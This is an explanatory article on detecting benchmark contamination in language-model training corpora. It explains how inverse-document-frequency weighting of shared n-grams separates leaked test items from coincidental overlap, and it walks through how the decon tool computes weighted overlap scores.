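# Weighting rare n-grams by inverse document frequency to detect benchmark contamination in training corpora

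## Leaked test items, shared phrases and memorisation

Benchmark contamination occurs when developers train a language model on text that includes material derived from the questions later used to test it. A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and its training corpus is the collection of documents it learns from, most of them web pages. Such corpora are large. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, describes a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is, in the simplest case, the share it answers correctly. To find contamination, developers search the corpus for word sequences that also occur in the benchmark. Because unrelated texts share word sequences too, some tools give a shared sequence more weight the fewer documents contain it. They measure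 rarity with inverse document frequency (idf), a measure from information retrieval that search engines use to rank pages.

### How test items reach a training corpus

A benchmark consists of evaluation items, each made up of one question, its answer and any passage it refers to. Items can enter a corpus without anyone intending it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmark designers publish their test sets on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers collect them. Many benchmarks also reuse text that was already public; the questions in the reading test SQuAD, for instance, are about Wikipedia paragraphs. Anyone who tests a model through a company's online interface also sends the company the questions, which it may store and later train on.

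Some test items reach a training corpus indirectly, through pages that quote or reuse them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index over 46 terabytes of text and traced a handful of matched items to the pages that held them. Papers and blog posts had quoted questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as examples. Other benchmarks and online quizzes had borrowed items from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, were already on the web before they became a benchmark.

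Test items can also leak through synthetic data. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and a model that has seen a test set may reproduce parts of it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) examined CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5, and found rephrased versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark.

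A score on leaked items is hard to interpret because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. The newer problems may be harder, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares four public base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base came first with an average of 85.2. When the researchers marked as wrong every item that the model could write out without having been shown it, its average fell to 68.6 and it came last. Its real ability is probably somewhere between the two figures, since it might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, but these results don't show where.

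### The overlap test

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The question "Where do you buy vegetables?", from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, has three 3-grams: "where do you", "do you buy" and "you buy vegetables". The basic overlap test measures the share of these that appear in a training document. A page containing "where do you buy fresh fish" has two of the three, an overlap of 67%.

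Xu and colleagues found the whole question on a web page, an overlap of 100%. The page is a jumble of unrelated lines of dialogue, in which someone is late and someone else is being honest about their emotions, and it has nothing to do with the benchmark. This is a false alarm, in which the method flags a training document that was not derived from the item. The opposite error is a miss, in which the method fails to flag a document that was derived from the item.

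Short n-grams match by accident, and long ones stop matching as soon as somebody changes a word. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write 11 million arithmetic questions, without drawing on the GSM8K test set, and then checked them against that set. At 13 words, 22 questions matched; at 8 words, about 38,000 did. The true number of copies could be almost anywhere in that range, or above it if the model had paraphrased test questions.

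Developers have mostly identified leaked test items by looking for matching sequences of a set length. For GPT-2, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI reported the percentage of a test set's 8-grams that also occurred in the training data. For GPT-3, it searched for shared 13-grams, ignoring case and punctuation, and cut each match out of the training text along with a window of 200 characters. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), adds that the filter skipped any 13-gram found in more than ten documents. Google's PaLM counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the corpus. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes removing spaces and symbols, drawing three random 50-character strings from each item, and flagging the item if any of them occurs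 in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta counted a token as contaminated if it lay in a matching run of more than ten tokens, with up to four mismatches allowed. It called an item clean if less than 20% of its tokens were contaminated and dirty if more than 80% were. Apart from GPT-3's cut-off for common phrases, all these rules give equal weight to every matching sequence of the required length.

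### Overlap, derivation and memorisation

Discussions of contamination often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a training document shares text with a test item, that the document's text was derived from the item, and that the model has memorised the item.

Overlap is a fact about two strings of characters, and a corpus search settles it.

Text in a corpus derives from a test item if a person or model produced it by copying, quoting, translating or rewording that item. Contamination, or leakage, properly means that the corpus contains such text. A search can supply evidence of derivation but cannot observe it, and derived text may not match the item, while matching text may not be derived from it. Overlap without derivation is called coincidental overlap, a slightly misleading name because the two texts may share a source. The overlap rule used for GPT-3 flagged 94%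 of the items in DROP, a reading test, but every matching training document turned out to contain only the passage and none of the questions or answers. The passages came from the web, where the crawler had also found them. A harder case is a contest problem that both a benchmark and a web page copied from the original exam paper. Strictly, the page does not derive from the benchmark, but it gives away the question and perhaps the solution, so for practical purposes it counts as a leak.

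This is one reason to check which part of an item matched. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish corpora that contain only an item's input text from corpora that also contain the prompt and the correct answer, and they say the usual definitions overlook this difference.

It is just as easy to reword a test item so that an overlap test finds no match. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." Yang and colleagues give a paraphrase that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." Each sentence has five 3-grams, and they have none in common, so the overlap test returns zero even though a person sees at once that one is a copy of the other. Weighting the matched sequences can't help in such cases because there are no matches to weight. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026)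 reports that fragments of solutions, discussion records and synthetic data can also remain in a corpus after the exact questions are gone.

A model has memorised a specific text if it retains that text after training. A corpus search cannot establish this, because it shows only whether the text was in the training data. The Llama 2 paper points out that an item's matching pieces may be scattered over many documents, in which case the item probably never appeared whole in training. Even if the training data contains a complete copy, the model may retain nothing usable from it.

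Testing for memorisation means prompting the model, and a verbatim completion is weaker evidence that the text was in the corpus than it seems. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first. They deleted every occurrence of those sequences from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them word for word. In some cases near-copies or shorter fragments had survived the deletion. In others the text was predictable, such as numbers counting upwards. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%, which suggests that surviving near-copies explain most of the completions.

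Predictability does not explain everything a model recites. When asked to solve one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in test-set order, each with its reference solution. One of the four contains the original's misspelling "examble". It is very hard to see how a model could produce this text without having trained on a copy.

The best evidence on whether memorised text has raised a score comes from matched training runs, which differ only in whether the flagged text was removed. Few developers can afford to train a large model twice for this purpose, so most have only a corpus search from which to judge how likely derivation is.

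### What the shared text turns out to be

Zhang and colleagues sorted sequences that various test sets share with The Pile, an open training corpus of about 800 gigabytes, into types. They give examples but no counts, so their list doesn't show which type is most common. The examples do help in judging how reliably a match indicates that one text was derived from another.

Some matches are stock phrases. Some questions on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, contain the words "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". This phrase is fourteen words long, enough to trigger a 13-gram rule, but it carries no information about any particular question. Zhang and colleagues note that such a match suggests the corpus contains LSAT questions or others like them, but not that it contains this specific question. Answer options can also produce misleading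 matches. Yang and colleagues show two different questions about group theory, a branch of algebra, that share the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True" in the same order, which makes a run of twelve matching words if the option letters are counted.

Other matches are quotations. NarrativeQA, which tests story comprehension, and The Pile both contain a line from the end of Charlotte Brontë's *Villette*: "Reader, they were the three happiest years of my life". The match is long, exact and distinctive, but both copies come from the novel, not from a leaked question.

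Some matches are names several words long. A test that asks models to fill in missing product data matched on "AF-S DX Nikkor 18-55mm f/3.5-5.6G VR Lens". Any shop or reviewer that mentions the lens will write nearly the same string, because there is no other precise way to refer to it.

The last type of match is the leaked question, which is what the search is meant to find. The example from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is the statement that if K is a normal subgroup of H, and H is a normal subgroup of G, then K is a normal subgroup of G. The statement is false, and algebra textbooks warn against it as a common mistake, so a page containing it may be a copy of the test item or may just be teaching algebra. Zhang and colleagues cautiously define this type as a match that may indicate that the core of a question is present.

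A single match is therefore weak evidence of derivation, and accidental matches become more likely as the corpus grows. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applied GPT-3's method to a corpus almost five times as large and warned that the number of false positives might have increased as a result. Matches that cover nearly all of a question are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues called a question dirty only if at least 80% of its 50-character strings occurred in the corpus. A language model then classified between 1% and 3% of the dirty questions as false positives, depending on the corpus. Those were mostly very short questions, like the one about vegetables. The hardest cases are in between, where a document shares some of an item's sequences and one has to decide whether those sequences indicate derivation.

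### Document frequency and its inverse

Rarity weighting tries to make that decision by counting. Choose a set of documents, called the reference collection, and for each n-gram count how many of them contain it at least once. That number is the n-gram's document frequency, df. Ten occurrences in one document count once. The inverse document frequency of an n-gram g in a collection of N documents is

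idf(g) = log( N / df(g) )

An n-gram that occurs in every document has an idf of log 1, which is zero, and rarer n-grams have higher idfs. Because of the logarithm, making an n-gram ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to its idf instead of multiplying it by ten.

Suppose the reference collection has 1,000,000 documents and a test item consists of three n-grams. Two are stock exam phrases, each found in 10,000 documents, and the third is an unusual phrase about Janet's ducks, found in 2. With natural logarithms, each stock phrase has an idf of log 100, or 4.6, and the phrase about the ducks has an idf of log 500,000, or 13.1. A document's weighted overlap with the item is the total idf of the matched n-grams divided by the total idf of all the item's n-grams, here 22.3. An old exam paper that contains only the two stock phrases has a plain overlap of two thirds and a weighted overlap of 9.2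 / 22.3, or 41%. A page that contains only the phrase about the ducks has a plain overlap of one third but a weighted overlap of 59%, so the weighting ranks it above the exam paper. Scanning tools such as decon base their scores on this ratio.

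## Why a rare shared phrase is stronger evidence than a common one

Idf began as a rule of thumb for document search. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, argued that a search term found in many documents does little to separate the relevant ones from the rest, so a match on a rare term should count for more. Her weights were whole numbers that rose by one each time a term became about half as common. In a collection of 200 documents, a document matching a query on terms found in 3 and 7 documents scored 13, while one matching on terms found in 15 and 43 documents scored 8. On three test collections, this weighting did substantially better than counting the matching terms.

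Spärck Jones offered little theory to explain the result. The explanation that matters for contamination comes from treating document counts as probabilities.

### From document counts to probabilities

Pick a document at random from the reference collection. The probability that it contains the n-gram x is df(x)/N, the share of documents that contain it. As Robertson (2004), in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, points out, idf is then the negative logarithm of a probability:

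idf(x) = log( N / df(x) ) = −log( df(x) / N ) ≈ −log P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that an unrelated document contains x. A random document can stand in for an unrelated one, because almost every document in a large collection is unrelated to any given test item.

Now suppose that n-grams turn up in unrelated documents independently of one another. The probability that a document contains both x and y is then P(x) times P(y), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

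−log( P(x) × P(y) ) = idf(x) + idf(y)

The summed idf of the matched n-grams measures how unlikely the shared text is to appear in a document unrelated to the benchmark item. This probabilistic interpretation also explains why idf uses a logarithm. Robertson notes that a weight proportional to N/df would fit the original intuition equally well, but adding such weights would have no meaning in terms of probability.

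In the example of Janet's ducks, a random document contains each of the two stock exam phrases with probability 1 in 100. If the phrases occur independently, it contains both with probability 1 in 10,000, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, the sum of the two idfs. It contains the phrase about the ducks alone with probability 1 in 500,000.

A small probability of coincidence doesn't by itself make derivation likely, because a large collection has many documents in which a coincidence could occur. Among a million unrelated documents, about 100 would be expected to contain both stock phrases and about 2 to contain the phrase about the ducks. If the collection also holds one real copy of the item, with all three phrases, a page with both stock phrases has about 1 chance in 101 of being the copy, and a page with the phrase about the ducks has 1 chance in 3. The rare phrase is much stronger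 evidence, but a page matched on that phrase alone is still more likely to be unrelated than to be the copy.

The probabilities are also estimates that depend on the collection used for counting. Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, computed the idf of 53 words in five successive years of Associated Press news stories. The 1989 values correlated at 0.75 with the 1990 values but only 0.48 with the 1992 values. All 53 words occurred about 1,000 times in 1989, so the comparison leaves out the gap between very common and very rare words, which is large and presumably more stable. Still, a developer who counts in one collection and scans another should expect some error.

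### How much of the item a copy keeps

So far the calculation has covered only unrelated documents. A full comparison also needs the probability that a document derived from the item contains x, since a copy may leave some of the item out. Robertson and Spärck Jones worked out the general case for search in 1976. Let p be the probability that a relevant document contains a term, and q the probability that an irrelevant one does. If terms are independent within each of the two groups, the best ranking comes from adding up this weight for every query term that a document contains:

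w = log( p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) )

For contamination, read "relevant" as "derived from the test item". The collection supplies an estimate of q, which is df/N. Nobody knows p in advance, so the simplest course is to assume the same value for every n-gram. When q is small, the weight becomes

w ≈ idf(x) + log( p / (1 − p) )

If derived documents keep half of the item's n-grams, p is 0.5, the second term is zero, and plain idf remains. Robertson considers this a stronger justification for idf than the popular argument from information theory that idf measures the information a term carries. That argument gives no reason to count only the terms in the query, since every term in a document carries information.

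Lee (2007), in *IDF Revisited*, derived idf within the same probabilistic model from a simpler assumption than earlier authors had needed. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) surveys several families of argument, including one based on significance testing, in which a term matters if it appears in a document more often than chance would predict. This resembles the use of idf in contamination searches, but it concerns how often a term recurs within a document, while an overlap test checks only whether an n-gram is present.

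The assumption about p needs more attention in contamination work than in search, because websites that republish a benchmark question usually reproduce nearly all of it. If copies keep 90% of an item's n-grams, the second term is log 9, or 2.2, which is added to the weight of every matching n-gram, common or rare. Plain idf leaves this term out, so it somewhat underweights common n-grams relative to rare ones. With the term included, rarer n-grams still get higher weights, but the difference is proportionally smaller.

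A 2001 proof by Papineni, which Robertson discusses, is closer to the problem of finding leaks. Papineni used a whole document as the query and asked which weights would best retrieve that same document. Under an independence assumption, the answer is idf. Robertson observes that the proof assumes exactly one relevant document, which contains every term in the query. In contamination detection, this corresponds to a single verbatim copy. However, Papineni's result concerns the sum of the weights, while tools such as decon divide this sum by the item's total, so a verbatim copy gets the same score whatever the weights.

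### Where the weights change the score

Suppose an item has 20 n-grams. Twelve come from a stock template and have an idf of 3 each, and eight are distinctive and have an idf of 12 each. In a collection of a million documents, an n-gram with an idf of 3 appears in about 50,000 documents, and one with an idf of 12 appears in about 6. The item's total idf is 12 × 3 + 8 × 12 = 132. The table shows how five pages would score if each n-gram is five words long. At that length, changing one word in the middle of a passage breaks five n-grams.

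| What the page contains | Plain overlap | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The template only | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| The distinctive part only | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| The whole item, with one template word changed | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The whole item, with one distinctive word changed | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| The whole item, word for word | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, plain overlap flags the page that has only the template and misses the one that has the distinctive part. Weighted overlap does the opposite. This result does not depend much on the value of p. Adding the bonus of 2.2 to every match changes the weighted scores to about 0.35 for the template page and 0.65 for the page with the distinctive part, so only the second page is still flagged.

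The verbatim copy scores 1 in both columns, and it would do so under any set of positive weights, because the matched n-grams are then all of the item's n-grams and the same sum stands above and below the line. A page with no matches always scores 0 for a similar reason. Weighting can therefore change the score only of a partial match. A short formula shows by how much:

weighted overlap = plain overlap × (mean idf of the matched n-grams / mean idf of all the item's n-grams)

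For the page with only the template, this gives 0.60 × 3/6.6, or 0.27. If all of an item's n-grams are equally rare, the fraction is 1 and weighting doesn't change the score. This can happen with document counts in very large corpora.

The third and fourth rows show a drawback of weighting. Each page differs from the item by one word, and most readers would call both copies. Plain overlap gives them the same score, but weighting lowers the score far more for the page whose distinctive part changed. Someone who adapts a problem is likely to change the names and numbers and keep the standard wording, so weighting makes some lightly edited copies harder to find, although it also protects against coincidental matches on templates.

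Dividing by the item's total also discards the size of the sum, which measured how improbable a coincidence would be. "Where do you buy vegetables?" and a long, unusual word problem both score 1 when a page contains them in full, although the summed idf might be 20 for the first and 200 for the second. The ratio measures how much of the item a page covers, with the rarer parts counting for more. A tool that uses the ratio therefore needs a separate safeguard for short questions. The scan in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and also requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

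### Overlapping n-grams and shared topics

The independence assumption is false for n-grams, most obviously because neighbouring n-grams share all but one of their words. The ten-word line from *Villette* quoted earlier contains six 5-grams. Suppose one document in a million quotes the line, and these 5-grams occur nowhere else. Each has a probability of one in a million, and multiplying the six gives 1 in 10^36. But any document that quotes the line contains all six, so the true probability that a random document contains them all is still one in a million, and the summed idf is six times too high.

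Search engines that index single words are much less prone to this error. With n-grams, it means that a summed idf can't be reliably converted back into a probability. The ratio of the matched sum to the item's total is less affected, because repeated counting inflates both. Longer passages still tend to count for more, which is reasonable in a measure of coverage.

One remedy is to keep only some of the n-grams. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, searched about 757,000 scientific papers for copied text using 7-grams. They converted each 7-gram into a number, slid a twelve-word window along the text and kept only the 7-gram with the smallest number in each window. This reduced the number of stored 7-grams by a factor of about 3.6 and still found every shared run of at least twelve words. They did this to save memory, which was possible because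 overlapping 7-grams carry redundant information. The method also reduces double counting but does not remove it, since the remaining 7-grams may still overlap.

Dependence between separate phrases is harder to deal with. Some phrases tend to occur together because they belong to the same topic or genre. An exam paper that contains one of two stock exam phrases will probably contain the other, so both might occur in several thousand documents instead of the 100 expected if they were independent.

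Church and Gale measured how single words were distributed across 85,432 news stories from 1989. "Somewhat" and "boycott" each occurred about 1,000 times. "Somewhat" appeared in 979 stories, close to the 1,007 expected if its occurrences had fallen at random. "Boycott" appeared in only 676, against an expected 1,003, because a story about a boycott tends to use the word several times. Church and Gale attribute this clustering to hidden variables such as topic, author and style. They suggest that the best search terms are those whose distribution departs furthest from chance, and that these tend to have middling frequencies. The usual practice instead gives the highest weights to the rarest terms, however they are distributed.

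Their argument poses a problem for contamination detection, because a word that clusters by topic is useful for finding stories about boycotts but not for finding leaked questions, where unrelated documents on the same subject cause false alarms. If one web page in ten million contains the false statement about normal subgroups from the earlier discussion of MMLU, its idf is 16.1. If one in ten pages that discuss normal subgroups contains it, its idf among those pages is only 2.3. A page that matches an algebra question is very likely to be about algebra, so the second figure is a better measure of the evidence, and an idf computed over the whole web overstates it.

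Robertson's version of the theory assumes only that terms are independent among relevant documents and, separately, among irrelevant ones. They may still be correlated across the whole collection, as good search terms usually are. Robertson calls this only slightly more realistic than assuming full independence. It helps even less with detecting leaks, because independence fails among the irrelevant documents, where exam papers and algebra notes form their own clusters. Counting document frequencies separately for each subject would solve part of the problem, but it would leave fewer documents for estimating each frequency.

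### Copies and common sources

Summed idf only tests whether the document is unrelated to the item and shares its words by accident. If that is ruled out, at least three explanations remain. The document may derive from the item, the item may derive from the document, or both may have taken the words from another source. The document would contain the same rare n-grams in each case, so their rarity can't distinguish between these explanations.

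Weighting can even make this kind of false alarm more likely. A sentence quoted from a novel or an encyclopedia article is often the most distinctive text in a test item, while the question may be as plain as "What is the main idea of the passage?" A page that reproduces only the quoted passage gets a high weighted overlap without revealing anything about the question or its answer. OpenAI described a related case when it filtered the training data for GPT-3. A test set might be based on a Wikipedia article that quotes one line of a book, and the first version of the filter would match that line and delete the whole book.

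Program code raises the same difficulty. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that, in an open training corpus of 346 million documents, about 342,000 share a 13-gram with the coding test HumanEval and about 304,000 with MBPP, another coding test. The researchers distinguish "source overlap" from a leak of the test set and suggest that large code collections naturally contain snippets of common programming problems. This is plausible for exercises such as testing whether a number is prime, which programmers solved in public long before they appeared in a benchmark. The match counts alone cannot show how many of these documents contain only such overlap.

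When a training document matches text written specifically for the benchmark, usually the question, a common source is an unlikely explanation. However, idf does not show which part of the benchmark item matched.

### Other ways to discount common phrases

Several tools do not account for rarity, or handle common phrases without idf. Stanford's overlap tool, which Zhang and colleagues used to produce their examples from The Pile, appears to be in the first group. Its instructions, in Stanford CRFM's *Data Overlap*, describe settings for n-gram length and text normalisation but no weighting by frequency. This is consistent with the number of stock phrases among the examples.

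OpenAI chose GPT-3's cut-off of ten documents after inspecting the 13-grams above it. Most contained common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate or similar material that OpenAI wanted the model to learn. Such a cut-off is a crude form of rarity weighting, in which an n-gram gets a weight of 1 if it appears in at most ten documents and 0 otherwise. In the example with 20 n-grams, it would discard the template, so the page with only the template would score 0 and the page with only the distinctive part would score 1.

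Ignoring every n-gram found in more than ten documents is simple and often good enough, but it cuts off weight too abruptly. In a collection of a million documents, an n-gram's idf falls only from 11.5 to 11.4 when its document count goes from 10 to 11, while the cut-off takes it from full weight to none. The scan therefore misses a test item that eleven websites have copied word for word, although this is a more serious leak than an item copied once. A fixed count also corresponds to a different idf in collections of different sizes. In a billion documents, an n-gram with an idf of 12 occurs in about 6,000 of them. If a test item had 20 such n-grams and no others, the cut-off would discard them all and the scan could never find the item.

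Spärck Jones tested the same choice between removing common terms and giving them less weight. In one collection of 541 documents, she deleted the 73 terms, out of 1,341, that appeared in 20 or more documents. Across her three collections, such deletions lowered the highest recall a search could reach (the share of relevant documents it could find) by at least 30 per cent. In one collection it fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Her comparison favours weights over cut-offs, but it applies only partly to contamination detection. About half of the terms in her queries were very frequent, whereas a long test item usually has plenty of rare n-grams left after the common ones are removed. Short questions in ordinary words are more like her queries.

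GPT-3's cut-off of ten is still in use. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the guide to a filter in its NeMo Curator software, gives ten as the default. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages, used that software and removed English source documents whose matched n-grams occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. OpenAI counted the documents that contained an n-gram, but NVIDIA's guide describes counting every occurrence across the corpus. As described, the filter would exempt a question that a single page printed eleven times. Robertson reports that in document search, weights based on total occurrences have generally worked less well than idf.

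Microsoft instead drew up a list of exempt phrases for its Phi-4 model. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the developers collected 13-grams that were common in Wikipedia and in the training data and tried not to remove text because of them. One is "a true true b false false c true false d false true", almost the same run of answer options that led to a false match between two group theory questions. A second step compares 7-grams and divides the number of matches by the number of 7-grams in the training text or the test item, whichever has fewer. The list makes it easy to see which phrases the filter will ignore, but it has the same sharp boundary as a cut-off because a phrase is either on it or not.

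The filter behind MixtureVitae relies mainly on the benchmark itself. It first deletes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and then forms 13-grams from the remaining words, so a match requires a longer stretch of the original text. Hand-written patterns remove boilerplate and exam instructions. Finally, the filter discards every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training split, the questions released for training. This last step finds templates without a reference collection, because wording that recurs in both splits is unlikely to identify one test question. It doesn't remove phrases that are common on the web but absent from the training split, and it can't work for a benchmark without one. It also makes the filter miss a test question that is nearly identical to a training question.

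None of these methods distinguishes a phrase that many people wrote independently from one that many people copied from the same place. Both have a high document count, but only the first is weak evidence of copying. Citron and Ginsparg addressed this by connecting papers that had an author in common and discarding a 7-gram as common only when it occurred in at least four groups of papers with no authors in common. An author who reused a paragraph in ten papers thus counted once. The rule removed about 4% of the stored 7-grams. They acknowledge that it could hide a passage that others had independently copied at least three times, but say that this is rare and that papers containing such a passage usually share other, less common text.

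The theory requires the probability that somebody would write the phrase without having seen the benchmark item. Counting the separate groups of authors who used the phrase approximates this better than document frequency does, but it needs reliable author lists, which scientific papers have and most web pages lack. For web text, removing duplicate pages before counting is a partial substitute, but it misses questions that different sites have copied into otherwise different pages.

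## How a weighted overlap score is computed

Decon is an open tool that flags training documents as contaminated based on their weighted overlap with benchmark items. The Allen Institute for AI wrote it for Olmo 3, a family of open language models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the method step by step. Decon is meant to detect derivation, but it uses only token counts, not the meaning of either text, so most of its rules are attempts to infer derivation from overlap.

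### From benchmark items to an index

Decon first lowercases the text, standardizes punctuation and spacing, and splits it into tokens. A configuration example in *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the page for a Python version of the tool, sets the n-gram length to 5 tokens. A long word can span two or three tokens, so a 5-gram may cover fewer than five words. The examples below count every word as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

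Each evaluation item then becomes a record containing a question and, optionally, an answer and a passage. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate this with a short passage about the Eiffel Tower, the question "What year was the Eiffel Tower constructed?" and the answer "1889". The answer appears on many pages about the tower, and in a real benchmark the passage would often come from a page that the crawler had also found. Only the question is likely to be the benchmark's own wording. Decon therefore searches for questions first, and looks for the answer and the passage only near a question it has found. A page that reproduces only the passage is never scored, which avoids much of the trouble with quoted novels and encyclopedia articles.

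Ettinger and colleagues began scoring components separately to fix two problems in the first version of decon. It missed copies of SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing error, and it mishandled DROP, whose items are short questions about a passage. Decon now treats the question as the main evidence and uses the other components as support when the question is short or has been edited. They also changed how decon handles multiple-choice items. The earlier version matched the label of the correct option (A, B, C or D), but a single letter appears near almost any question. Decon now matches the full text of the option, which made its flags more precise.

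With the items in this form, decon builds an inverted index, which lists the items that contain each n-gram. The index covers the benchmarks rather than the training corpus because the benchmarks are far smaller and fit in memory. Most n-grams in a training document occur in no benchmark, so the design makes failed lookups fast. One table maps each benchmark n-gram to a short number, and a second maps that number to the list of items. If an n-gram is missing from the first table, decon skips the second. AllenAI's *Decon*, the tool's introductory page, shows a scan of 5.2 million web documents that took just under three minutes.

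### Searching a training document

To save time, decon looks up only a sample of each document's n-grams, taken at a regular interval. Ettinger and colleagues describe the sampled n-grams as non-overlapping, so with 5-grams the shortest possible interval is five tokens. At that interval, any copied passage of nine tokens is certain to produce a hit, because it contains five consecutive 5-grams and decon looks up one in every five. In general, a copied passage must be at least n + s − 1 tokens long to guarantee a hit, where s is the interval. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes using decon with 8-grams and an interval of three tokens, which makes the minimum length ten tokens.

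Sampling therefore misses very few copies of long items, but it misses more copies of short ones. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" has only one 5-gram, so a scan that looks up every fifth 5-gram would find about one copy in five.

When a lookup succeeds, decon examines the surrounding text. Suppose the sampled n-gram is "of focal length 20 cm" and three physics questions in the benchmarks contain it. Ettinger and colleagues call these three questions the active set. Decon moves left and right from the hit, one token at a time. At each step it looks up the new n-gram and records a match for each of the three questions that contains it and a miss for each that doesn't. A question leaves the active set when it reaches 11 misses, and the expansion ends when the set is empty or decon reaches the end of the document. For each question, decon then has a list of the different n-grams that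 the question shares with that stretch of the document.

Decon never compares the document and question texts directly, so a document could in principle contain a question's n-grams in a different order and still match. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but have not come across any such cases. This is unsurprising, because each n-gram shares four of its five tokens with the next, which largely fixes their order.

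The allowance of 11 misses lets the expansion continue past small edits. With 5-grams, replacing one token in a copied question produces five misses. If misses add up over the whole expansion, as the description suggests, a question stays in the active set after two separate replacements and drops out at the third. Inserting k tokens into a copy produces k + 4 misses, so the expansion can get past an insertion of six tokens but not seven. The same allowance would be too small for long n-grams such as 13-grams, where one changed word in the middle of a question produces 13 misses in a row and the expansion would stop before reaching the other side.

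Some n-grams, likely including phrases such as "which of the following is", occur in so many benchmark items that a match on one rarely leads to a real copy. Ettinger and colleagues call these hot n-grams, and decon does not expand from them. When it hits one, it moves forward one token at a time until it reaches an n-gram that is not hot. If that n-gram occurs in a benchmark, decon expands from there. Otherwise, it goes back to sampling.

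This is much milder than GPT-3's cut-off for common phrases, because it only stops hot n-grams from starting an expansion. As described, they still count towards the score when a more distinctive n-gram starts the expansion. Only an item made up entirely of hot n-grams would be impossible to find.

### The overlap formula and its reference collection

For each question that the expansion has matched, decon computes the weighted overlap:

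O = Σ idf(x) / Σ idf(y)

Here x runs over the matched n-grams and y over all n-grams in the question. Both sums count each distinct n-gram once. Decon also applies this ratio to passages and long answers. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots, uses a variant with idf-weighted 5-grams from question stems and answers.

Ettinger and colleagues write that decon computes the idf sums for the benchmark items while it builds the index, before it reads any training text, but they do not name the reference collection that supplies the idf. AllenAI shows a command that takes a folder of training documents and a folder of benchmark items, but no external table of phrase frequencies.

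The timings of the example scan also support the conclusion that Decon makes no earlier pass over the corpus to count n-grams. Decon spent 39 seconds on the index and 176 seconds on detection. At the reported rate of 34 microseconds per document, one pass over 5.2 million documents accounts for all of the detection time. A counting pass would have taken at least as long, which is far more than the 39 seconds spent on the index.

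The reference collection must then be the set of evaluation items, where N is the number of items and df is the number of items that contain the n-gram. Neither the appendix nor the introductory page states this outright, but the counts have no other obvious source. *K2-Horizon* likewise describes an index built from benchmark items, with 5-token n-grams by default. Counting in the training corpus would mean reading the corpus twice, so using the evaluation items saves a great deal of time. However, a phrase that is common on the web gets the highest possible weight if it occurs in only one benchmark item.

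### Why short items need a closer match

Because the ratio takes no account of an item's length, decon adjusts for it separately. Ettinger and colleagues introduce the rule with the sentence "Less informative short texts require stronger matches", and then print a formula that multiplies the overlap O by a factor depending on the length L in tokens:

- 1, if L is 20 or less
- 1 − 0.2 × (L − 20)/30, if L is between 20 and 50
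- 0.8, if L is 50 or more

Read literally, this does the opposite of what the sentence describes, because short matches keep their full score and long ones lose a fifth of it. A 60-token question copied word for word would score exactly 0.8, which is also decon's default threshold, so changing one token would be enough for it to escape detection. A 15-token question would still reach the threshold with a fifth of its weight missing.

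The formula makes sense if the factor is the score that a match has to reach. A text of up to 20 tokens must then match perfectly, one of 35 tokens must reach 0.9, and one of 50 or more must reach 0.8. The names of the two settings that hold the length limits, "perfect_match_decay_start" and "perfect_match_decay_end", fit this reading, because the demand for a perfect match decays with length. The factor's lower limit also equals the default threshold, which would be an odd coincidence otherwise. The reading is consistent with *K2-Horizon*, which requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

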